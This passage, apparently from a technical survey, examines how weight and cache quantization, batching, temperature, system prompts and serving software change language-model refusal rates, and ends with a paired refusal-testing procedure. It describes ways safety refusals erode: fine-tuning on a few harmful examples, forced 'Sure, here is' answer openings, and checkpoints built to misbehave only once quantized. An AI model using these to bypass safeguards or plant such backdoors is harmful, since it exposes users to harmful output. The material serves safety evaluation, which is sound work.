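| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | see below |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
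| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | see below |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Q2_K (near miss) | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

The other four AWQ and GPTQ rows are all for Qwen models. Their refusal rates fell by 14 to 48 points, but their quality scores fell too, so an operator would have had some warning.

The quality scores in this study are BERTScore, ROUGE-L and a coherence score based on sentence embeddings, not perplexity. The matrix shows that some configurations pass a text-similarity check while refusing less, but not whether a perplexity check would have missed them. The choice of score also matters, because Phi-2's BERTScore rose under GPTQ while its coherence fell by 6.2 points. An operator watching coherence would have noticed a problem.

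Kadadekar also calculated, within each model, how each quality score correlates with each safety score across the formats. There are 36 such pairings, and in every one the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This sounds like strong evidence that the relationship differs between models, but noise would produce nearly the same result. If quality and safety were unrelated, each of the six models would show a positive or negative sign at random, and the chance of seeing both signs would be

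$$1 - 2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.97$$

About 35 of the 36 pairings would then split by chance. The result fits the claim that these quality scores don't predict refusals, but it adds little to the individual rows of the table.

### How the study counted refusals

The refusal figures that define a hidden-danger row come from a search for about 15 stock phrases. According to Banterhearts, the search misses hedged refusals and contractions such as "I can't". For Mistral 7B at 8 bits, it found refusals in 23.6% of answers, while a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, found them in 91.3%. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, a summary from the same research project, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.013 between automated classifiers and judge models on AdvBench, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers fall into one category, but a value this close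 to 0 still means the two methods are not interchangeable.

None of the three GGUF rows in the table would reach the 10-point limit if it were based on the judge's labels. Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S lost 13.6 points by the keyword count but only 3.6 by the judge's. The largest judge-measured change Kadadekar lists for GGUF is 8.2 points, an increase in Phi-2's refusals from 70.0% to 78.2%.

The AWQ and GPTQ losses are mostly smaller when measured by the judge than by the keyword search, but they remain large. For one of the 7B models, the judge-measured losses may even be larger. Kadadekar's largest judge-measured changes are 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, more than any of the smaller models lost. If both documents count in the same way, those figures belong to a 7B model, most likely Mistral, whose refusals the keyword search barely detects.

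Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers, and none of the ten rows changed category. This is limited support for the categories, because they appear to be based on the keyword count, which a new judge cannot affect.

The Phi-2 row is also a poor test of whether compression removes trained refusals. Banterhearts lists the model as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, without giving a source. Microsoft released Phi-2 as a base model and said it had not used that method to align the model.

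A larger problem is that the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library, while their baselines and the other GGUF files ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp. So the formats that lost their refusals all ran in different software from the formats that mostly kept them. Banterhearts states that every format received the same prompts and templates. But Ollama normally adds a model's chat template automatically, while a Transformers script has to add it explicitly, and a chat model may refuse less without its template.

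Two details in the data make this explanation plausible:

- Llama 3.2 1B scored about 8 points higher on BERTScore and more than 25 points higher on ROUGE-L after compression to 4 bits. Rounding errors very rarely improve a model that much. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the model answering harmful prompts at length instead of refusing briefly, but the quality prompts were summaries, questions, code, creative writing and classification tasks. A difference in prompt formatting or answer length would explain the gain better.
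- Phi-2's most common opening under GPTQ changed from an apology to "answer 1 research and identify", which reads like the continuation of a worksheet.

This doesn't prove that the losses come from the software. Running the 16-bit models in Transformers on the same refusal prompts would settle whether they do, and Kadadekar had already loaded those models there to study their internal activations. Until then, the matrix is good evidence that switching to a new checkpoint and a new serving program together can remove refusals, but much weaker evidence that AWQ or GPTQ rounding does.

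### Other tests of the same formats

Prasad and Pal (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ precision, using six sampling temperatures. The 161 configurations produced about 322,000 responses, which a panel of six models judged.

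With 4-bit weights, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer) stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safety before compression and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, and that sampling temperature is the larger risk.

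Three other studies tested AWQ on models in Kadadekar's matrix. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested Llama 3.2 3B on 400 jailbreak prompts. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) covers Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of harmful questions. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested Mistral 7B v0.2, also on two sets.

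| Model with 4-bit AWQ weights | Refusals lost in the 51-row matrix (keyword count) | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7 points | harmful compliance up 1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 14 points | attack success up 0.4 and 1.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9 points | safe answers down 1.2 and 1.7 points |

These studies used different prompts, judges and AWQ software, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, the matrix shows a much larger loss for all three models. Kaya also tested GPTQ on Llama 3.2 3B and found that the model complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often than the 16-bit version, whereas in the matrix its refusal rate fell by 20.9 points. If AWQ and GPTQ rounding regularly caused losses as large as Kadadekar's, at least one of these comparisons should have been closer.

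Model size could explain part of the gap. By the keyword count, Llama 3.2 1B lost more than 60 points under AWQ and GPTQ, Llama 3.2 3B lost just over 20, and the two 7B models lost between 12 and 19. None of the other studies tested a model as small as 1 billion parameters, unless Prasad and Pal's nine models include one. But size can't explain the differences in the table above, which compares models of the same size.

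### Rankings that reverse between models

Kharinaev and colleagues compared four quantization methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B: AWQ; QUIK, which leaves some important values unquantized; and QuIP# and AQLM, which store one code for several weights at a time. They tested the models on OpenSafetyMini, a set of 1,067 questions they selected because a model would probably decline them. A judge model labelled the answers and agreed with human experts 92% of the time.

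| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B, safe answers | Mistral 7B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama also gave safe answers more often with 2-bit AQLM weights than with 4-bit QuIP# weights. An operator therefore can't pick a method from a general ranking or assume that more bits mean more refusals.

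Human experts labelled some of the Llama answers and found 7.4% unsafe at 16 bits, 7.8% with 4-bit QUIK and 13.5% with 2-bit QuIP#. The share of garbled or repetitive answers rose from 0.7% to 6.3% in the 2-bit version, so an operator who read a few dozen of its ordinary answers might have noticed a fault.

The same study also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B deliberately modified to remove its refusals. This version scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the same as the original. On OpenSafetyMini, however, its share of safe answers was 63.3%, compared with 93.1% for the original. A model can choose the safe answer on a multiple-choice test and still write an unsafe one, so a multiple-choice safety score can't replace a refusal test.

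### Whether the exact rounding error matters

The best explanation for these conflicting results comes from Kaya, who compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in the same software. In one setting, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote its whole answer. In the other, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant answer and measured how often the model continued it.

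With the default 4-bit format of MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, the share of jailbreaks that Llama 3.2 3B complied with fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, while the share of harmful answers that Qwen2.5 3B continued rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Each of these two models changed in only one of the two settings, and Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either.

Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so the model hadn't simply become safer. This is a reason for caution about any study that reports lower attack success after compression without testing harmless prompts.

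Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Subtracting the original weights from the 4-bit ones gives the exact rounding error. Kaya added different versions of this error to the 16-bit weights and repeated the tests:

| What Kaya added to the 16-bit weights | Qwen2.5 3B, harmful answers continued | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| The rounding error | +4.8 points | −10.7 points |
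| The same error with its sign reversed | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Random errors of the same size (average of six) | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |

The effects of the random errors averaged close to zero, although individual errors moved Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. The real error moved each model in a definite direction, and its effect grew roughly in proportion when Kaya scaled it from half to double size. The results for the reversed errors are less certain, since neither is statistically significant alone.

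If this holds more widely, two 4-bit files of the same model can differ in safety because their rounding errors differ. AWQ and GPTQ both use sample text (calibration data) to decide how to round, so changing the sample changes the error. Kaya's comparison of formats supports this, since AWQ reproduced most of the change in Qwen2.5 3B but not the change in Llama. Q4_K_M, a GGUF quantization level, did not change either model significantly. This agrees with Kadadekar's finding that no Q4_K_M file changed judge-measured refusals by more than 2.7 points.

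Conversions can also fail. Kaya's GPTQ version of Qwen2.5 3B had a perplexity about 11,000 times that of the original, while the same tool produced a working version of Llama. One bad file can make a whole format look dangerous, although any perplexity check would have caught this one.

Perplexity was a poor guide to the smaller changes in behaviour. Measured on the 16-bit models' own answers to harmless prompts, the 4-bit format raised perplexity by about 4% for Llama and 15% for Qwen2.5 3B, yet Llama's behaviour changed more. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, raised Qwen's perplexity by 30% without significantly changing how often it continued harmful answers. With half of the rounding error, Llama's perplexity rose by only 0.5%, but the share of jailbreaks it obeyed fell by 5.8 percentage points. Although Llama became more likely to refuse in this case, a perplexity check would miss a similar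 change towards obeying just as easily.

Kaya's results also suggest that a few flips in one direction mean little until the tester has counted the flips in the other. An 8-bit version changed the label on 3% to 10% of the prompts in the setting with a supplied opening, without significantly changing the overall rate. Those answers were often close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so ordinary prompts should flip less often.

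Kaya's judge model measured no 4-bit change close to the 60-point losses in Kadadekar's matrix. A specific rounding error can explain why studies disagree by 5 or 10 points, but the largest losses need another cause, such as the 1B model's size or the change of software.

### Fine-tuning during quantization

Some methods train the model further while quantizing it, to recover lost quality. In *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this training had a much larger effect than the number of bits. The paper measures how four methods affect Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct.

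Three of the methods need training examples. AQLM, as used here, fine-tunes the model after compression; LLM-QAT trains it with simulated rounding; and QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights on top of the quantized ones. The team gave each method ten examples, which were either ordinary conversations or harmful requests with harmful answers. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 0.3% on AdvBench.

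| Method | Ordinary examples, 8-bit | Ordinary examples, 4-bit | Harmful examples, 8-bit | Harmful examples, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 83.2% | 85.3% |

The 8-bit and 4-bit results are nearly the same, while the choice of fine-tuning examples changes the rate by more than 40 points. If rounding were the main cause, 8 bits should have done much less damage than 4. The fine-tuning is the more likely cause, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which slight fine-tuning weakened safety at full precision. Fine-tuning a 16-bit model on the same ten examples would have separated the two effects, but they did not do this.

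The fourth method, AWQ, involved no fine-tuning. The team tested it under altered sampling settings meant to provoke harmful answers. Under those settings, the attack success rate rose 12.6 points, from 29.8% for the unquantized model to 42.4% for 4-bit AWQ. The paper sets the 42.4% next to a baseline of 0.3%, which doesn't include the effect of the altered settings, so the rise is easy to overstate. For Gemma, the comparable rise is 8.5 points, from 9.4% to 17.9%.

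General quality scores gave little warning. On MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversations out of 10, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 6.65 before compression and between 6.40 and 6.71 at 4 bits. On AlpacaEval, another test of helpfulness, its score fell from 71.4 to between 63.9 and 68.4, a drop some operators would have noticed.

An operator who downloads a quantized checkpoint should therefore find out whether its publisher fine-tuned it and on what data. A publisher can also deliberately prepare a checkpoint that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only when quantized.

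### Stereotyped answers and perplexity

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, studied a different trained behaviour, declining to guess. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. None of these questions can be answered from the text provided, so the correct answer is always "unknown". For example, a question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them is forgetful. They asked three models each question five times at each of five precisions, which gave 911,100 answers.

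The table shows the rise in perplexity and the share of questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer but the compressed model gave it at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Newly stereotyped, 4-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit | Newly stereotyped, 3-bit | Perplexity, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2% | +4.0% | 6.0% | +27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | +2.8% | 17.7% | +10.2% |
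| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4% | +10.5% | 21.1% | +83.3% |

The abstract states that perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but the paper's figures show this only for Mistral-7B. The claim that standard quality metrics miss the problem is also too strong at 3 bits, where an alarm set at a 5% rise in perplexity, the illustrative threshold from the cache results, would have flagged all three models. At 4 bits the alarm would not have flagged Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B, so the changes it would have missed are again the smaller ones.

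Random sampling would make a few questions look newly stereotyped even without compression, and the team did not rerun the 16-bit models to measure how many. The 8-bit results suggest the number is small, because only 0.1% to 0.9% of questions changed at 8 bits. The measure also counts changes in only one direction, so it misses the many questions that always drew a stereotyped answer at 16 bits but drew it less often at 3. The net effect was still harmful, because stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% of all valid answers and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

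Qwen2.5-7B held up best of the three models here, although it lost 90% of its AdvBench refusals when Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed its cache to 4 bits. The two studies measured different behaviours, but the contrast is a good reason not to infer a model's tolerance for one kind of compression from its tolerance for the other.

*QuantiBias* (2026) gives examples at much lower precision. It lists prompts in several languages that a model answered neutrally all six times at 5.2 bits per weight but with a stereotype at least once in six at 1.1 bits. For many of these prompts, only one of the six answers changed. The list includes only prompts whose answers got worse, so it can't show how common the problem is.

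### Models released in low precision

All of these comparisons need a higher-precision version of the model, and some developers no longer publish one. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-OSS-120B with most of its weights already in MXFP4. For such a model, the baseline is the checkpoint the developer released and presumably tested. Converting it to 16 bits stores the same rounded values in a larger format, so it doesn't recover a more precise original.

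The results above are weak evidence about models trained with the rounding in place. Kaya found that converting Llama 3.2 3B to MXFP4 after training lowered the rate at which it obeyed jailbreaks by 16 points, but the study explicitly excludes models trained with the rounding. A developer that trains this way can correct for the rounding and test refusals on the exact weights it ships. The LLM-QAT results in Chen and colleagues show that training with simulated rounding does not by itself protect a model, but that training used ten examples, which is a poor approximation of a developer's full safety training.

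The closest evidence is the Beam developer's own comparison, in which the version with 4-bit weights had nearly the same overall refusal rate as the 16-bit version. If an operator then compresses the cache of such a model or converts its weights to another format, the result is a new configuration, which the operator should compare with the released checkpoint.

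## Batching, sampling and other settings that change refusals

Nearly every serving setting can change an answer, so in principle nearly all of them belong to the configuration. Operators can't rerun a safety test each time traffic rises, so they need to know which settings change refusals noticeably. On current evidence, these are the number formats, the software that runs them, the system prompt and chat template, and the sampling temperature. Batch size also changes some answers, but so few that one test under realistic load is probably enough. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

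### Why batch size can change an answer

A GPU works most efficiently on several requests at once, so serving programs group them into batches. With continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch as they arrive and finish. The batch size for a user's request therefore depends on how busy the server is.

In exact arithmetic the other requests would make no difference. But a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 16-bit floating point, for example, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, which gives:

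$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050$$

On the left, 2,049 can't be represented, so each sum rounds back down to 2,048. GPUs usually add in 32 bits, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't remove them. Matrix multiplication routines split long sums into pieces, and they may split them differently for a single request than for a batch of eight.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, doesn't prevent this. If the first word of a refusal and the first word of a compliant answer have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and the model then continues from that word. Kaya reports that two models regenerated 100 answers identically from the same 16-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, whose predictions on reference text were almost the same, only 7% to 35% of answers matched the originals token for token,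 depending on the model.

### How often batching changes refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests the same prompts under different batch conditions with greedy decoding and counts the labels that change. It pairs safety prompts (harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about social bias) with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. If batching only changes answers at random, labels should change about equally often for both kinds of prompt.

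| Study | What Kadadekar varied | Scored answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Batch size, three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters | 31,410 | 0.51% of safety labels changed, 0.14% of the others |
| B | Batch size, 15 models | 127,224 | Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as the others |
| C | Which other requests shared a batch of eight | 14,250 | No overall effect detected |
| D | The GPU routines, on 55 cases that had changed before | 110 | 22 changed with standard vLLM, none with batch-invariant routines |

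The 0.51% in Study A is mostly measurement error. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scorer had misread. This lowers the estimate to about 0.16%, or one answer in 600. It also removes nearly all of the gap between safety prompts and ordinary questions, although the 0.14% for ordinary questions may also contain errors.

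Study B found no general gap either. Its safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, but they came from a keyword search without the same hand check. If three-quarters of these flips were also errors, the worst model's rate would be about 0.6%. More answers moved towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81).

The best predictor of how often a model's safety labels changed was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of this correlation is expected, because a label can't change unless the text does. Measuring text changes is still useful because an operator can compare texts without a judge. The type of alignment training did not predict these label changes.

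The null result in Study C is weak evidence of no effect. The study could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, about thirty times the corrected rate from Study A. Kadadekar could also confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 went towards unsafe answers, but this count pools three conditions, so one fragile prompt could appear in it several times.

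Study D gives the clearest evidence about the cause. With `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, which makes vLLM use routines whose results don't depend on batch size, every change in label or text disappeared. But 33 of the 55 cases also kept their labels with standard vLLM, so many of the original flips may have depended on the earlier hardware or software, or on scoring errors. Kadadekar reports no slowdown from the setting.

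Kadadekar also acknowledges that only one person did the hand check, that all tests used greedy decoding, and that the results don't extend to very large models or to clusters that split a model across GPUs.

The paper advises operators to test quantization before batching, because quantization had much larger effects in companion studies. That advice isn't independent of the weight results in the previous section, because Kadadekar is also the sole author of the study of 51 weight configurations and both papers belong to one research programme. Chimeraforge's *technical report 142* describes those configurations, and its *Conclusive Report 138-143* combines results on batching and quality scores. The largest losses from weight quantization in that programme may come partly from a change of serving software, so the true gap between the effects of quantization and batching could be smaller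 than the paper implies.

The programme also has not shown that the effects of quantization and concurrent requests are independent. *Conclusive Report 134-137* acknowledges that its deployment advice adds the two effects without testing them together. There is some reason to expect an interaction. Kaya cites a study of sixteen models in which quantization narrowed the margins between competing decisions, so smaller rounding differences could change an answer. An operator should therefore test a 4-bit configuration at the batch sizes it will serve.

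### Sampling temperature

Many deployments pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. The temperature $T$ controls how much randomness there is. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the chance of picking it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model at $T = 1$ has a 90% chance of opening with a refusal and a 10% chance of agreeing to help. The chance of agreement falls to 2.5% at $T = 0.6$ and rises to 25% at $T = 2$, while greedy decoding ($T = 0$) always refuses. A user who sends the request ten times at $T = 1$ has a 65% chance of getting at least one agreement. A higher temperature also makes the model refuse more often when it would otherwise narrowly accept, so the average refusal rate may barely change while single answers become much less predictable.

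Measurements mostly fit this pattern. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the average success rate of single attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat changed little between sampling settings, but more prompts had some chance of success at high temperature. The rate for the 7B version rose more clearly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.0. Compliance across the paper's four models was lowest at 1.0, possibly because some answers no longer made sense. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports more harmful answers at temperature 0.7 than at 0 for Llama-based models, but no clear difference for Mistral-based ones.

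The effect also appears in newer models. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested models including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B at temperatures up to 2.0, which is higher than most deployments use. Its method switches to greedy decoding for prompts it identifies as likely to be refused. The method preserved more of the refusals seen under greedy decoding than ordinary sampling did in 207 of 210 combinations of model, dataset and random seed, and tied in the other three.

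Prasad and Pal tested six temperatures from 0 to 1.0 at each of three precisions and found that temperature and low precision did not systematically amplify each other's effects. Their index of the combined effect ran from −0.195 to +0.045, where negative values mean the two changes together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. However, 4-bit weights didn't raise attack success for seven of their nine models, so in most cases there was little damage for temperature to amplify. Temperature alone had a large effect on consistency, and their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0 for vulnerable models.

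*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found a similar pattern in accuracy. At every quantization level, Llama 3.1 8B lost much of its accuracy as temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the models that were robust to temperature remained so.

Xu and colleagues repeated their AdvBench test of compressed caches at temperature 0.6, excluding the least likely tokens from sampling. The table shows the conditional flip rates.

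| Model and cache | Greedy | Three sampled runs | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 15.2% | 14.0%, 14.0%, 18.6% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 90.5% | 88.9%, 89.7%, 90.7% | −0.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 0.8% | 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2% | +0.2 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | 91.8% | 86.4%, 87.6%, 87.6% | −4.7 points |

All four averages are within 5 points of greedy decoding. Xu and colleagues write that every run was also within 5 points, but one Gemma run was 5.4 points lower. Only Gemma's change is clearly larger than the spread between its runs, and it was a decrease in flips.

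The percentages match whole numbers of prompts if the team divided by the number of prompts the 16-bit model refused under greedy decoding, for example 46 and 61 out of 328 for Mistral-7B. If so, the test doesn't show how many of those refusals the 16-bit model would lose at temperature 0.6. It does show that refusals collapse under compression with or without sampling.

### Prompts, answer openings and software

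A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, for example to tell the model to decline harmful requests. The cache holds keys and values for this text too, so compressing the cache rounds them along with those for the user's message.

Xu and colleagues ran their main tests without a system prompt and then added one about safety. The safety prompt helped at 3 and 4 bits. With a 2-bit cache, it lowered the conditional flip rate by 35.0 points for Mistral-7B, 32.7 for Mistral-Small-24B and 22.9 for Mixtral, but raised it by 10.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's refusals depending on a few layers that compression damages badly, while refusals in the other three models depend on many layers.

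Few operators would use a 2-bit cache, because Mistral-7B would still lose nearly half of its AdvBench refusals even with a 35-point improvement. But a safety prompt that works at 16 bits may work differently, or even backfire, with a heavily compressed cache.

The chat template wraps each message in the format the model learned in training and also adds text. Llama's template can insert the current date, so Kaya fixed that date to make runs on different days comparable.

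Some servers let the caller write the first words of the model's answer, which can hide an effect of quantization. Kaya measured a 10-point drop in jailbreak compliance for 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B, but the drop shrank to 1.3 points, which isn't statistically significant, when the answer had to start with "Sure, here is".

The maximum answer length had little effect. Llama's drop in Kaya's test was still 10.7 points on a comparable set of prompts when the limit was tripled, and when Xu and colleagues doubled it, none of the labels for 50 prompts changed. But a low limit makes answers harder to label. Kaya's judge and human labels disagreed on 27.9% of the answers that the limit cut off and on 12.9% of the others.

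Software can matter even when the number of bits stays the same. In Kaya's tests of Qwen2.5 3B, the llama.cpp file (Q4_K_M) used 5.00 bits per weight, including scales, and caused no significant change. An MLX version with the same number of bits continued harmful answers 4.1 points more often than the original. Even a 16-bit baseline can vary. When Xu and colleagues reran Qwen-2.5-7B in a separate software session, its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 69.5% to 64.0%, a net loss of about 30 prompts out of 541. They attribute this to small numerical differences between environments. IFEval doesn't measure refusals, but the drop is a good reason to rerun the baseline alongside the compressed model instead of reusing an old score.

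### Ranking the settings

The table lists the settings roughly in order of their largest measured effect. The cache, system-prompt, temperature and environment results come from Xu and colleagues, the weight result from Kaya and the batching results from Kadadekar. The weight figure is based on human labels of answers whose opening Kaya supplied. The judge model measured the same rise as 6.2 points, but it missed many harmful answers. Mistral-7B's flip rate varied by 4.6 points between sampled runs that differed only in random seed, which gives a sense of the noise.

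| Change | Largest effect measured | Compared with noise | New refusal test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit to 4-bit cache | 90.3% of refusals lost; none in the sturdiest model | Far larger for fragile models | Yes |
| Safety prompt with a 2-bit cache | 35.0 points fewer flips, or 10.5 more | Larger | Yes, for any new system prompt or template |
| FP8 cache, e4m3 to e5m2 | From 7 to 30 flips among 99 refusals | Larger | Yes |
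| 16-bit to 4-bit weights in the same software | Qwen2.5 3B continued harmful answers 19.4 points more often | Larger for this model, but the 95% interval is wide (6.0 to 33.4 points) | Yes |
| Software environment | 5.5 points on IFEval | Unclear, and not measured on refusals | Yes |
| Temperature 0 to 0.6 with a compressed cache | 4.7 points fewer flips | Within it for three of four models | Yes, with several answers per prompt |
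| Batch size | 2.39% of safety labels in the worst model, without a hand check; about 0.16% in Study A after one | Too small for most tests to detect | Once, at the served load |
| Other requests in the batch | None detected | Effects below 4.7 points remain possible | No |

The order in the middle of the table is uncertain because the studies used different models and measures. The effects of the environment (5.5 points) and temperature (4.7 points) are too close to rank. Temperature deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because it makes individual answers unpredictable even when the average doesn't change.

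Every new or fine-tuned checkpoint needs its own test, and so does every new GPU generation, because the long-context fault appeared only on Hopper cards. Operators should also retest when they turn on speculative decoding, which coincided with lower refusal rates even at 16 bits, or when they start serving much longer contexts than those tested. Higher traffic doesn't require a new test if the earlier one covered the server's largest batch size.

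## A paired refusal test for one configuration

In the basic refusal test, an operator sends the same harmful and harmless prompts to the baseline and to the new configuration (the candidate), labels both sets of answers, and counts the prompts whose label changed. Xu and colleagues test compressed caches this way, and Kadadekar tests batching similarly.

### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts before looking at any results. Include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and some ordinary questions with known answers.
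2. Run all of them through the baseline with the system prompt, chat template, software version and batch size of the real server. Use greedy decoding, and let the answers run long enough to finish.
3. Restart the server and run the baseline again to measure noise.
4. Change only the setting under test and run the same prompts through the candidate.
5. Give all the answers to one judge in random order, without showing which configuration wrote them. Have it label each answer as a refusal, as compliance or as unusable text.
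6. Count the changes in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.
7. Read the pairs whose label changed.

The system prompt used in step 2 can change the result. When Xu and colleagues compressed Mistral-7B's cache to 4 bits, the model lost 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals without a system prompt, but only 0.6% with a safety prompt in both runs. These percentages are consistent with a baseline that refused 512 of the 520 prompts with the safety prompt and 328 without it. An operator who serves the model with such a prompt but tests without it would reject a configuration that might be fine. Testing with the prompt but serving without it would hide a real loss.

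The ordinary questions in step 1 are the same kind of control as in Kadadekar's batching study. An operator should decide in advance which prompts count as controls, because the choice isn't always obvious. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is a control in that study but a safety test in Kadadekar's weight study.

Four counts describe the result for the harmful prompts. Let $a$ be the number that both configurations refused, $b$ the number that only the baseline refused, $c$ the number that only the candidate refused, and $d$ the number that both answered. Then:

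$$\text{conditional flip rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad \text{change in refusal rate} = \frac{c-b}{a+b+c+d}$$

These formulas leave out unusable answers, which the operator should count separately.

### Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache

Xu and colleagues report the refusal rates and the flip rate for this configuration, and the other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Candidate refused | Candidate complied | Total |
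|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline refused | 278 | 50 | 328 |
| Baseline complied | 44 | 148 | 192 |
| Total | 322 | 198 | 520 |

The conditional flip rate is 50/328, or 15.2%. The refusal rate fell only 1.2 points, from 63.1% to 61.9%, because 44 prompts changed in the other direction.

The flip rate's denominator matters when comparing studies. Xu and colleagues also define an unconditional flip rate, which divides by all 520 prompts and would be 9.6% here. They report 15.2% for both rates on AdvBench, so the unconditional column appears to repeat the conditional figures.

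McNemar's test checks whether the changes lean in one direction. It ignores the prompts whose label stayed the same and asks whether the others could have split like coin tosses:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(50-44)^2}{94} = 0.38$$

The p-value is about 0.54, so there is no evidence of a net shift. The 94 changes would have had to split about 57 to 37 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The overall refusal rate may still have changed, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.8 percentage points to a rise of 2.5.

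The refusal rate estimates how often the server will help with requests like these, and on that measure the compressed model is about as safe as the original. The flip rate estimates how many of the baseline's refusals still hold. An operator who has promised a customer that the model declines certain requests can't keep relying on a 16-bit test if about one refusal in seven has gone. The flipped requests are also worth reading because the counts don't show how harmful each one is. If the 50 newly answered requests were about weapons and the 44 newly refused ones were about petty fraud, the model would have become more dangerous with almost no change in the refusal rate.

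The same subtraction works at the other bit-widths:

| Mistral-7B cache | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | – | 63.1% |
| 8-bit | 9 | 10 | 63.3% |
| 4-bit | 50 | 44 | 61.9% |
| 3-bit | 56 | 58 | 63.5% |
| 2-bit | 263 | 27 | 17.7% |

At 3 bits the refusal rate was slightly above the baseline, although 114 prompts had changed label. Compression to 3 or 4 bits seems mostly to have switched borderline prompts between refusal and compliance, in both directions. The model became clearly more compliant only at 2 bits.

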